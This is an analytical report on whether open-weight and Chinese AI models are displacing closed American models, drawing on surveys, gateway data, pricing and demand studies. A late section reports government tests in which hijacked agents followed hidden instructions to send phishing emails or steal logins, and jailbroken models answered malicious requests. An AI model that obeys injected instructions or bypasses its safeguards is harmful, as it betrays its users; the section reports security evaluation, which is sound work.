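Composer hardly appears in the usual statistics. Anysphere offers Composer 2.5 only in its own products, so the model can't appear in OpenRouter's rankings, and payment records show only Cursor's name. Even a perfect record of which model each developer selected would just show "Composer". A researcher could reasonably count that as American because Anysphere did most of the training, or as Chinese because Anysphere started with weights from Beijing.

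Nobody outside Anysphere knows how much Composer adds to the use of Chinese models, because Cursor's users can also choose Claude and GPT. JetBrains found that 12% of professional developers worldwide used Cursor at work in mid-2026, down from 18% in January. If half of them did most of their work with Composer, about 6% of professional developers would be relying on a model built on a Chinese one. That would be a large group to leave out of the count, though much smaller than the 39% who use Claude Code. The 12% also includes developers in China, where 16% used Cursor.

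A default setting can affect spending even if it doesn't change the model. The standard version of Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, handyai reports. For interactive work, Cursor defaults to a faster version that costs $3 and $15, six times as much. A developer who keeps the default therefore adds six times as much to any estimate of spending as one who does the same work with the standard version.

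### How one agent can move a ranking

Some coding agents are open source and let users connect to almost any model, often through a router. According to JetBrains, 7% of professional developers used OpenCode, the best known of these agents, by mid-2026, and 42% had heard of it. In the Pragmatic Engineer's survey, about a quarter as many people used OpenCode as used GitHub Copilot, but nearly as many named it as a favourite. Its use dropped at the very largest companies.

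These agents make it easy to try Chinese models. In June a developer on the blog kau.sh (2026) recommended OpenCode's $10 "Go" plan as a way to "push Kimi 2.6 hard". Someone on such a plan has chosen a subscription as much as a model, and might use a different model if the plan's selection changed.

A popular agent that sends its requests through OpenRouter could raise a model's ranking there by making it the default. The 50-step coding task described earlier uses about 2.2 million input tokens, so 200,000 developers each running five such tasks every working day would use about 11 trillion tokens a week. That would have put their model fourth on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, ahead of Tencent's Hy4 flash. The ranking would be the same whether the developers had compared the options and picked that model or the agent's maintainers had picked it for them.

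A default model has a larger effect on usage when it is free, because developers have less reason to switch. When the free period ends, the tool's maintainers may change the default again, and token usage would shift to the new model just as quickly.

A sudden rise in a model's token use is easier to interpret if we know how many apps it comes from. If the model gains tokens in dozens of unrelated apps at once, many people have probably decided that it's good. If nearly all the gain comes from one agent, the most likely explanation is a changed default or a giveaway. OpenRouter's opt-in list of apps helps only a little in telling these cases apart.

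### What surveys ask about models

Surveys can ask developers which models they chose, including developers who don't use routers. The largest recent one is Stack Overflow's, which drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries in 2026. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were "neck and neck" among model providers, with Google a distant third. Slightly more people wanted to keep using Anthropic's models than OpenAI's. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot must all have ranked below Google, however widely developers had tried them.

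Like most surveys of developers, Stack Overflow's relies on volunteers. Our World in Data warns that people who often visit the site are more likely to see the survey, so the respondents may not represent developers in general. Many respondents also skip questions. Fewer than half (14,428 people) answered the 2026 question about their attitude to AI (Stack Overflow, 2026).

The 2025 edition gives more detail on open-weight models. It asked respondents which models they had used in their development work over the previous year and which they hoped to use in the next. The list included DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and 16,474 people answered (Stack Overflow, 2025). For each model, the "admired and desired" chart shows the share of respondents who wanted to use it and the share of its past users who wanted to continue. The chart doesn't show what share of respondents had used each model,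 but the two figures together limit how high that share could be.

At most about 8% of respondents had used Qwen, for example. Only 4.3% wanted to use it in the coming year, and that group includes the 53.8% of past users who wanted to continue. Dividing 4.3% by 0.538 gives the upper limit of about 8%.

| Model in the 2025 survey | Wanted to use it | Past users who wanted to continue | Highest possible share of past users |
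|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | 51.2% | 61.2% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet | 33.3% | 67.5% | 49% |
| DeepSeek (reasoning) | 17.1% | 51.5% | 33% |
| Llama | 12.5% | 48.3% | 26% |
| DeepSeek (general) | 11.4% | 51.2% | 22% |
| Mistral | 8.0% | 49.6% | 16% |
| Qwen | 4.3% | 53.8% | 8% |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true shares are probably somewhat lower. Few developers outside a specialist group seem to have knowingly used Qwen for their work, even though it was already one of the most downloaded model families in the world. DeepSeek had reached far more people, but about half of those who had used its reasoning model didn't want to keep using it, compared with a third of Claude Sonnet's users. These figures predate Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the price cuts of 2026, so they're useful mainly as a starting point.

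The Pragmatic Engineer asked 906 respondents about models in early 2026, before Composer 2 came out. Most were in Europe or the United States, which makes this one of the few surveys that mainly cover the West. Respondents mentioned Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 more often than all other models combined. Chinese and open-weight models had well under half of the mentions, because the remainder also included GPT and Gemini. The respondents subscribed to a software engineering newsletter and had a median of 11 to 15 years of experience, so they may know better than most developers which model they use.

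JetBrains asked about tools instead. Its survey has the most carefully built sample of these surveys, with regional quotas and statistical weighting, and reports some results for the United States separately.

| Coding tool | Professional developers using it at work, January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% (47% in the US) |
| GitHub Copilot | not given | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
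| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| OpenCode | not given | 7% |

Claude Code and Codex normally run on their makers' own closed models, so their rise is good evidence that developers were adopting closed models in the first half of 2026, especially in the United States. Their rise also fits Menlo's estimate that the two products account for most spending on coding tools. The rows for Copilot, Cursor and OpenCode show very little about which models developers use, because each tool can run several.

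Surveys can disagree widely even about which tools developers use. Stack Overflow reports that 66% use Claude Code and 59% use Copilot, while JetBrains reports 39% and 21%. Stack Overflow's percentages may cover only people who use coding agents, who make up 66% of its AI users. If so, Claude Code's share of all its AI users would be about 44%, close to JetBrains' figure, and Copilot's would be about 39%, still nearly twice what JetBrains found. Differences in who answered and in what counts as using a tool could explain the remaining gaps.

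### Trying a model and relying on it

The share of developers who have used a model can be a misleading guide to how much they use it. In a 2025 survey of web developers, 45% had used DeepSeek, not far behind the 55% to 60% who had used Claude, Copilot or Gemini, according to WeAreDevelopers. In the same year, no more than 0.3% of the American businesses in Ramp's records paid DeepSeek directly. The figures aren't directly comparable, because developers can quickly try a free chatbot and many of the respondents weren't American. But most of the 45% evidently weren't using DeepSeek as a tool their employers paid for. WeAreDevelopers likewise notes that 91% had tried ChatGPT, but that it wasn't necessarily the model they used most.

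Asking developers which tool they use most is less likely to overstate their reliance on it than asking which tools they use at all. JetBrains asked both questions and found that 39% of developers used Claude Code at work and 31% used it more than any other tool. About four in five of its users therefore relied on it as their main tool. The major surveys don't give both figures for Kimi or DeepSeek, so they don't show whether Western developers depend on these models or use them only occasionally.

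In Mozilla and SlashData's May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, so at least half used both. The survey's other well-known figures are 51% for open models in production and 63% for closed ones. SlashData says these are shares of the developers who used each kind. As shares of everyone surveyed, they come to about 40% and 45%. Closed models therefore had a slight lead in production, even though more developers had used open ones.

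Even when asked only which model they use most, some developers may not know. Some use an automatic mode that picks the model for them, and others work at companies that built their own coding agents, as Block, Meta and Google have. In the spring, Cursor users could truthfully have answered "Composer" without knowing that it was a version of Kimi.

Other developers know exactly which models they use but could fairly give more than one answer when asked which they use most. One, who writes at kau.sh, sometimes has GPT-5.5 draft a detailed plan and then has Kimi 2.6 carry it out. Kimi might produce most of the tokens in that arrangement, even though GPT-5.5 makes the decisions.

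Surveys about AI also tend to attract people who like it. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026), by a developer who had asked blog readers to take part, reports the results of an open survey with 7,258 respondents. They said that AI wrote 56% of their code on average, twice the previous year's figure. The survey's organisers acknowledge that developers who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to respond (quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*). If those developers also try more models, open surveys will exaggerate how many developers have tried Chinese ones.

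### What toolmakers could publish

Companies that make coding tools, such as GitHub, Anysphere and the makers of OpenCode, already have better data than any survey. They could publish the same two figures for their customers as Vantage's *Model index* (2026). Vantage, which sells software for tracking cloud bills, ranked 47 model families in August by their share of spending and by the number of distinct developers who spent money on each. The number of developers is valuable because one person who runs agents all night still counts once. The index covers only Vantage's customers.

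Toolmakers would also need to report how each model came to be used. If GitHub reported that 10% of Copilot's requests went to open-weight models, that figure alone would not show whether developers picked those models from a menu or an automatic mode picked them. Toolmakers should also name the base model behind each in-house model and give separate figures for the United States and Europe. Anysphere may be reluctant to do this while two House committees are investigating its use of Chinese models, but the base model for Composer is already public, and a usage share would not reveal any customer's code.

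A toolmaker could learn even more from an experiment in which half of its new American and European users start on Kimi and half on Claude, both groups pay the same price, and everyone can switch freely. If 40% of the Kimi group had moved to Claude after a month and 5% of the Claude group had moved to Kimi, that would be strong evidence that developers prefer Claude when price isn't a factor. Repeating the test with each model at its usual price would show how many accept Kimi to save money. If hardly anyone in either group switched, most usage figures from coding tools would mainly reflect which default model the toolmakers had chosen.

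## Whether open-weight models replace closed ones or add to them

An open-weight model displaces a closed one when a company uses the closed model less than it would have without the open-weight one. Rising open-weight use alone doesn't show this. Suppose a company sends Claude 100 million tokens a month, and a year later sends 150 million to Claude and 50 million to Kimi. Kimi has displaced 50 million tokens a month if the company would otherwise have used Claude for that work, even though its Claude use grew by half. If the work is new and wouldn't have been worth doing at Claude's price, Kimi has displaced nothing.

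Menlo estimates that enterprises' use of closed models, measured in tokens, also grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, so any displacement by open-weight models only slowed that growth. Menlo's other figures give a rough upper limit on the revenue closed developers lost. Enterprises use about 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens a month. At the average closed price of $0.70 per million, those tokens would cost about $24 billion a year and add about 23% to spending on closed models. The actual loss must be well below that, because companies wouldn't run all of those jobs at more than five times the open-weight price, and they would have run some of the rest on cheap closed models.

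### Companies that pay for both

Ramp found that 93.2% of businesses that paid a model-serving platform in June 2026 also paid Anthropic, 85.8% also paid OpenAI, and 96.4% paid at least one of the two. Their median AI spending per employee, already about 23 times that of AI-spending businesses in general, rose 21% from May. Ramp suggests that these companies are using cheaper models to do more with AI rather than to cut spending.

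The overlap shows that hardly any American businesses in Ramp's records have left closed models altogether. Platform customers are more likely to pay Anthropic than AI-spending businesses overall, of which a little under 80% do. The spending gap is weaker evidence because it compares different companies, and those on the platforms may have been spending heavily on AI long before they tried an open-weight model. The 21% rise could also come from a change in which businesses were paying the platforms that month.

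Neither figure can rule out that open-weight models are replacing closed ones within a company. For example, a software firm that spends $40,000 a month on Claude could move its document processing to GLM and cut its Anthropic bill to $5,000, which pays for its programmers' subscriptions. Anthropic would lose seven eighths of the firm's spending, but Ramp's overlap figure would still count the firm as an Anthropic customer.

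Databricks' figures on mixing models have a similar weakness. About 75% of companies on its gateway had used more than one provider by early November, and half had used three or more. But Databricks counts every provider a company has used since 20 July 2026, so a company that moved all its work from Claude to GLM in August would still count as using two providers in November. The count also doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones. A company that uses only Claude and GPT, which are both closed, counts as having two providers, while one that uses GPT and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS counts as having one.

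Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how companies divide their work among models, using company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50%. Most of those companies still used a single model for more than 90% of their work, although a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that companies were mostly experimenting.

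Azure's customers mainly used OpenAI's models at the time, so many of these companies were probably choosing between two versions of GPT. The records also end before the Chinese models' big gains. But they show that a count of suppliers can miss a large change in which model a company uses most. A company that already used both GPT and DeepSeek could switch its main model from GPT to DeepSeek, keep GPT for 5% of its work, and still have two suppliers.

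### Tasks that have moved

The best evidence that open-weight models replace closed ones comes from companies that say which task they moved. Lindy changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4, and Thomson Reuters plans to move document review from Claude to its Qwen-based model. Both companies were already paying for a closed model to do the work, so there is little doubt about what they would otherwise have used.

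A handful of cases can't show how common switching is. A company that tries Kimi for a month and goes back to Claude has little reason to announce it, so the public examples probably overstate how often a switch succeeds.

On a larger scale, DeepSeek's gains on Vercel's gateway between April and July came largely from Google, mainly because makers of consumer products switched from one cheap model to another. An open-weight model did displace a closed one there, but Google lost much less money than Anthropic would have lost on the same number of tokens.

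### What the price cuts show

In July, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, argued that closed developers weren't losing much work to open-weight models. Losing work would give them a reason to lower their prices, but there had been no broad price cuts. He wrote that this was partly because demand for cheaper models hadn't visibly hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

Forkast (2026) reports that in late July OpenAI cut the price of its low-cost model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% and the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20%. On 10 August Anthropic cancelled a price rise planned for September and kept Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Google then launched Gemini 3.8 Flash at half its standard price until the end of the year.

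By September, American businesses were paying an average of $0.68 per million tokens, 41% less than at the peak in March, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Kharazian found that growth in spending on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokens had also slowed, to about 2% a month or less by October.

By the reasoning from July, this should mean that open-weight models had begun to take business from the closed developers. But Kharazian wrote in September that the trends did not seem to come from open-source or Chinese models, because only 6.4% of AI-spending businesses used the platforms that provide them. That share is a poor test, because most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from a few advanced spenders, and Ramp had reported a month earlier that such spenders were buying more open-source models. If a few dozen of them moved some of their work to those models, OpenAI's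 and Anthropic's revenue would fall while the 6.4% stayed the same.

The cuts have at least three other explanations. One is that OpenAI was competing with Anthropic. In June the financial blog Awesome Capital (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which was trailing Anthropic in revenue, was considering drastic price cuts. Closed developers had also made large cuts when they faced much less pressure from open-weight models. YipitData (2026) notes that Anthropic lowered the price of its Opus line by 67% in late 2025, when Chinese models had about 1% of enterprises' API usage.

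Cheaper computing is another possible explanation. Models cost less to run each year, and developers normally pass on some of the saving by releasing a better model at a similar price. They seldom change the price of a model already on sale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that list prices of closed models changed in fewer than 5% of months in data from OpenRouter and an independent benchmarking company. An 80% cut to an existing model is therefore unusual, and lower running costs alone don't easily explain why Luna's price fell by 80% and Terra's by only 20% at about the same time.

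Customers may also have reached the limit of their budgets. The top 1% of spenders reduced their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, and Kharazian told Fortune (2026) that tokens were starting to be priced more like a commodity. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for all their staff, often replacing expensive closed models with cheaper closed ones such as Terra and Sonnet. This lowers the average price paid even if list prices stay the same. The August fall in spending may have been partly seasonal, because many engineers were on holiday. By October, total AI spending had reached a new peak, and the top 1% were spending 9% more than in September.

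Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter, but more slowly. According to Fortune's November report on its securities filing, revenue was $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, when it had grown 144%. Those percentages imply that revenue rose by about $5.4 billion in the third quarter and about $6.8 billion in the second. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The slowdown could reflect lost work, lower prices or simply the difficulty of more than doubling every quarter, and the revenue figures don't show how much each contributed.

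The choice of which models to make cheaper is a better clue. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* examines in theory what happens when a cheap open-source rival enters a closed developer's market. Users who gain little from AI take the cheap model, those who gain most stay with the premium one, and the closed developer does best by lowering prices for users in between. The summer's price cuts roughly fit this pattern. Luna now costs $0.20 per million input tokens, less than half the $0.435 that DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026). OpenAI was evidently worried about losing customers who shop on price, and DeepSeek was one of their main alternatives. Google's Flash models were another, so the cuts don't prove that open-weight models put pressure on OpenAI, but such pressure was probably part of the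 reason.

Price cuts are better evidence of competition than of displacement. Even a cut aimed at DeepSeek wouldn't show that DeepSeek had taken much work from OpenAI, because companies make such cuts to stop customers from leaving. The open-weight share of Databricks-hosted traffic levelled off at around 31% while OpenAI was cutting prices. If the cuts caused that, competition from open-weight models lowered what OpenAI earned on the tokens it kept.

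### What the demand studies found

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studies substitution more directly, using OpenRouter's public daily token counts from January to April 2025 to see how use of existing models changed when three new ones came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of DeepSeek and GPT-4o showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each quickly became popular without a visible fall in the use of any likely rival. The coding apps Cline and Roo Code each used a mix of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

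Fradkin concluded that some releases replace existing models and others expand the market. The method works only if nothing else important happened around the release and the new model didn't draw people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. The second condition is doubtful for a popular model. If a developer stopped buying GPT directly from OpenAI and came to OpenRouter for Gemini Flash, the switch would appear in the data as new demand, even though Gemini had replaced GPT. All three releases were also closed models, so the study can't show how an open-weight release affects demand for Claude.

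Demirer and colleagues, whose paper supersedes Fradkin's, found the same contrast across six releases on OpenRouter, again all closed models. They also studied the arrival of an open-weight model, DeepSeek R1, on Azure, but measured substitution by the share of companies using each existing model. That share wouldn't change if a company moved only part of its work to R1.

Their estimates of how demand responds to price help narrow the $24 billion ceiling. Among companies hosting the same open-weight model, a 10% lower price was associated with about 11% more tokens, an elasticity of roughly one. Total demand for tokens should respond less, since some of a cheaper host's extra customers come from other hosts.

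If the overall elasticity were one, companies would spend the same amount whatever the price, so without open-weight models they would have spent about $4.5 billion a year on closed models for this work, which is what they now spend on open-weight tokens. If it were one half, they would have spent about $10 billion. Menlo's figures imply that they spend about $104 billion a year on closed tokens, so the spending displaced would be roughly 4% to 10% of that. This calculation is crude because it assumes that the alternative was a closed model of average price. Companies may also find many more uses for cheap tokens over several years than they do in a few weeks, in which case less of the open-weight use would be displacement.

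*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimates how closely open-weight and closed models competed from August 2025 to February 2026. It uses a nested logit, a statistical model that allows products in the same group to be closer substitutes than products in different groups. When the price of one product rose by 10%, use of another product in the same group rose by about 1.3%, and use of one in the other group rose by less than 0.1%. On these estimates, a cheaper DeepSeek took customers mostly from Qwen and other open-weight models, and very few from Claude.

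The size of that difference is uncertain. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk had to group each developer's models into price and quality tiers and study the average price of each tier. Those averages can change when users switch models, even if no model's price changes. Lisk also had to assume a size for the whole market, and the estimates become unstable if that size is about two and a half times OpenRouter's or more. The thesis is reasonable evidence that the two groups were fairly separate a year ago, but weak evidence about whether they still are, because its data end before DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and the rapid growth of spring and summer 2026.

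In the most recent study, dated 2 December 2026, Zhang and colleagues followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading version lost half its share of spending within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third. Fradkin saw new Claude models mostly replace older Claude models in early 2025, but these results suggest that this pattern isn't typical.

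Zhang and colleagues could also see the mix of models inside each of 277 apps. The apps that used older models grew slightly faster than the rest, so the older models' entire loss of share came from changes within apps. This is the strongest evidence that developers routinely replace one model with another in a working product.

This loss of share isn't yet evidence that open-weight models replace closed ones, because the study doesn't divide the rivals into open and closed. GPT could have lost its place to Gemini, which is also closed. Claude's share of a coding app would also fall if the app kept Claude for writing code and added a DeepSeek feature that summarises files, although Claude would do the same work as before. And income can stay fairly steady while share falls. The median leading version lost more than nine tenths of its share in its first year, but OpenRouter's paid revenue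 grew about twelvefold over the same period, so the version earned only 8% less at the end of the year than at the start.

### Why buyers left cheap models unused

Open-weight models displaced little use of closed models in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models had about 21% of tokens and 4% of revenue, although they cost about 84% less than closed models and scored about 90% as well on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. After allowing for price and benchmark scores, they found that an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed one.

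Some buyers were paying more for closed models that scored worse than open ones. Qwen 235B, an open model, beat GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% to 67%) and coding problems (52% to 46%) and cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00, but GPT-4.1 still got far more use. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices on OpenRouter would fall by about 70% if users of closed models switched wherever an open model was both better and cheaper. Applying this to Menlo's estimate of the whole market gives savings of about $24.8 billion for buyers in 2025.

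The $24.8 billion figure depends heavily on benchmarks. A company may have had good reasons to prefer GPT-4.1, such as reliability, a contract its lawyers had approved, or prompts its engineers had spent months adjusting. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, trust in established brands and reluctance to use foreign models as explanations, but their data can't be used to separate their effects. The figure is better read as a measure of how much those reasons were worth to buyers than as wasted money.

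They also estimated what would have happened without open models, which bears more directly on displacement. If users of open models had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, their spending would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue. That increase, plus the 4% they already spent on open models, would have given closed developers an extra 5% to 8% of the platform's revenue. If the same users had bought closed models at the average closed price, the gain would have been about 25%. Most of the difference arises because cheap closed models such as Google's Flash Lite could have done much of the work. Closed developers therefore lose much less revenue when an open-weight token displaces Flash Lite than when it displaces Claude.

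The pattern of use has since reversed. By June 2026, open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that Tunguz could classify as open or closed. Open models were still about 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones in a 2026 version of Demirer and colleagues' paper, so a wider price gap doesn't explain the change. Better open models, growing familiarity with them, and new customers probably do.

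Yet even on OpenRouter, closed models are processing far more tokens than before. In November 2025 they had about two thirds of 7.18 trillion weekly tokens, or about 4.8 trillion. A year later the weekly total was 210 trillion, so even if closed models' share had fallen to 20%, they would still have processed 42 trillion, almost nine times as many. This fits Lambert's argument in the newsletter Interconnects that the two kinds of model are growing along separate paths, with closed models earning money from the most demanding office work while open ones spread more slowly through the rest of the economy. But nobody knows how many more tokens Claude and GPT would have processed if cheap Chinese models hadn't also been available on OpenRouter.

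### Records that would settle it

Companies that run gateways are in the best position to find out whether open-weight models replace closed ones or add to them. They would need to label each request by customer and task, such as "summarise a support ticket", and count finished tasks as well as tokens. They could then compare the months before and after a release like Kimi K3's in July 2026. Suppose Claude's use for ordinary coding had been growing by 10% a month and slowed to 2% after the release, while its use for long agent tasks, where Kimi is weaker, kept growing by 10% among the same customers. That would be good evidence of displacement. If Claude's growth hardly changed and the number of finished coding tasks jumped, Kimi would mostly be doing additional work.

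Such a study would have to run for several months. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment to a change in the available models. Another model is usually released before they finish adjusting, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one release.

A price change can be easier to study. On its own API, DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4.1-Flash at peak times as off-peak, and the price changes at known hours every day. If apps that use both DeepSeek and GPT sent more requests for the same task to GPT just after the price rose, the two models would be direct substitutes for that task. If the apps sent fewer requests to DeepSeek without sending more to GPT, much of DeepSeek's use at the lower price would be work that nobody would pay for a closed model to do. The comparison would need to leave out jobs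 that can wait until the price falls again.

The best test would be an experiment that gives some users access to a model and withholds it from others at random. Demirer and colleagues call this the ideal but had no way to do it. A large company could do it with its own staff by letting a random half of its teams use open-weight models for three months and restricting the other half to closed ones. It would have to count usage through subscriptions such as Claude Code, which may not pass through its gateway. If the restricted teams sent an average of 100 million tokens to Claude, and the other teams averaged 80 million to Claude and 60 million to Kimi, then 20 million of the Kimi tokens replaced Claude usage and 40 million added to it.

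## Whether the shift will last

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the share of American businesses paying the company rose to 0.3% and soon fell back to 0.1%. Skeptics expect the current shift to reverse too, because a new law, a security scare or the next closed model could end it. Others think companies have learned that routine work doesn't need the best model. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes a tool for building apps, told Gillin that it is wasteful for businesses to use the most advanced models for everything.

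The two sides often mean different things by "last", either staying with a particular model or continuing to use open-weight models. A company that switches from DeepSeek to Kimi and then to GLM hasn't stayed with any one model, but it has used open-weight models throughout.

### How long users stay with a model

The OpenRouter study by Aubakirova and colleagues measured loyalty to individual models by following groups of users who started on a model in the same month. A user who skipped a month and came back counted as active again. The study charts eight models, three of them open-weight. Most groups shrank quickly.

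A few groups of users stayed with a model, such as the first users of Claude 4 Sonnet. The group that started using GPT-4o Mini in July 2024 also stayed, but every later group soon left. The study explains this pattern by comparing it to Cinderella's slipper. Customers try each new model on problems that earlier models couldn't solve, or couldn't solve cheaply enough. When a model fits, they build software around it and have little reason to change. Later customers can choose among several models that do the job, so they keep switching.

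None of the three open-weight models kept a stable group of early users. Llama 4 Maverick lost users from every group at about the same fast rate. Retention for the two DeepSeek models was erratic, partly because some users left and came back. For example, the group that started with R1 in April 2025 grew again around the third month.

This is weaker evidence against open-weight models than it seems. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model, kept its users no better than Llama did. The study also tracks each model version separately, so someone who upgrades from one DeepSeek model to the next counts as having left. Suppose 100 people start on DeepSeek V3, and a few months later 60 use a newer DeepSeek model, 20 use Kimi and 20 use Claude. The study would count all 100 as having left, even though 80 still use open-weight models.

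The slipper explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't test it because they couldn't read the requests to see whether loyal users had a problem no earlier model could solve. If it is right, open-weight models start at a disadvantage, since they usually reach a given level of ability months after a closed model. They would win loyal customers mainly among those previously held back by price, such as a company that couldn't afford to run Claude on every email it receives.

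### How fast shares move on Databricks

Large companies can also switch models quickly. Databricks' index, summarised in Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), shows that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went from 7.2% to 38% of the closed-model tokens on Databricks' gateway between late September and early November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.5% to 0.6% over the same period, although it had the best score on Databricks' coding tests. Fable cost an average of $7.47 per task, compared with $1.62 for Opus.

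Some of this speed comes from companies choosing models centrally. Databricks didn't move its staff from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 because the improvement didn't justify the extra cost. It then made Opus 5.5 the default in Claude Code after finding that sessions cost 29% less than with its predecessor. Databricks has 12,000 employees, so one decision can change the model that thousands of people use.

The release of Opus 5.5 also tested whether a strong closed model could end the shift to open-weight models. During those six weeks, open-weight models kept about 31% of the tokens on Databricks-hosted models, even though OpenAI was also cutting its prices. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to have taken its tokens mostly from other closed models, though the comparison isn't exact because the figures for closed models include traffic to outside providers and the 31% doesn't. Opus may also have stopped the open-weight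 share from rising further.

DeepSeek's customers also faced a price rise on 16 August, when the company raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first list-price rise for an open model. Less than two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had become the most used developer on OpenRouter by number of requests, and in November it still had the two busiest models there. Its models remained much cheaper than Claude after the rise, so its continued popularity doesn't show what developers would do if the price gap closed.

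### Why companies adopt open-weight models, and why they refuse

Price is the reason companies give most often. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told Chan and O'Brien that he could pay "a handful of cents" per million output tokens instead of $30 to $50, and that more than 90% of people don't need Anthropic's best models. But price can draw customers back to closed models. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's main office for testing AI models.

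Control is harder for closed developers to match. A company with the weights can train the model further on its own data, as Thomson Reuters and Harvey did. Fortune reports that companies also want assurance that their data won't help to train a competitor's product. Together AI, which charges to host open-weight models, promotes them for the same reasons in SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026). A company that holds the weights is also less exposed if a supplier changes a model, withdraws it or loses the right to sell it.

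The best figures on reasons for refusing come from Mozilla and SlashData's survey, which asked developers what challenges they had with open models.

| Challenge | Western Europe and Israel | North America | All regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 25% | 26% | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 20% | 27% | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 27% | 26% | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 27% | 24% | 23% |
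| Model performance not good enough | 18% | 15% | 17% |
| No major challenges | 9% | 21% | 12% |

Each of the first two columns covers fewer than 300 people, so differences of a few points mean little. But North American developers were clearly more likely to report no major challenges. Western Europe was also one of only two regions where more developers used closed models than open ones. Evidence on Europe is scarce, but this suggests that figures from American companies may overstate the shift there.

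Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. The two groups were about equally likely to cite cost and compliance, but those who had stopped were more likely to cite problems with running the models. If those problems are why they stopped, hosting companies could win many of them back by running the models for them. But the survey covers only developers, and at a bank or hospital, lawyers who never tried the model may be the ones who reject it. Developers of closed models make approval easier by including security audits, support for American health-privacy rules and an option not to store customers' data.

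### What changes when an American company runs the model

Many objections to Chinese models are about the Chinese company's servers rather than the weights, so they don't apply when developers use a copy hosted on an American platform such as Databricks.

| Concern | Chinese developer's API | Copy on an American host |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and files reach a Chinese company | Yes | Not in normal use |
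| The developer can change or withdraw the model | Yes | Not once the host has the weights |
| Hidden instructions can hijack an agent | Depends on the model | The same weakness, though the host can add filters |
| Training has given the model a political bias | Depends on the model and language | The same, unless further training removes it |
| American law restricts the model | Possible | Possible |

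Hijacking matters most to companies that use agents. An attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. In the 2025 tests, agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole login details in a simulated office. When testers used a common trick to get round the models' safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

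Newer Chinese models can be much better at resisting hijacking. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the results don't depend on how Z.ai runs its service. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and measured the most effective one for each model. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Developers should therefore test each model rather than judge its security by whether it is Chinese.

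Political bias also varies by language. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. Such bias would be a serious problem in a news product but a small one in a tool that fixes code. Thomson Reuters succeeded in making Qwen more neutral, which suggests that further training can remove much of the bias.

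CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used CAISI's 2025 results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so its summaries need careful reading. But its report on GLM-5.2 includes findings that favour the Chinese model, which makes the measurements easier to trust.

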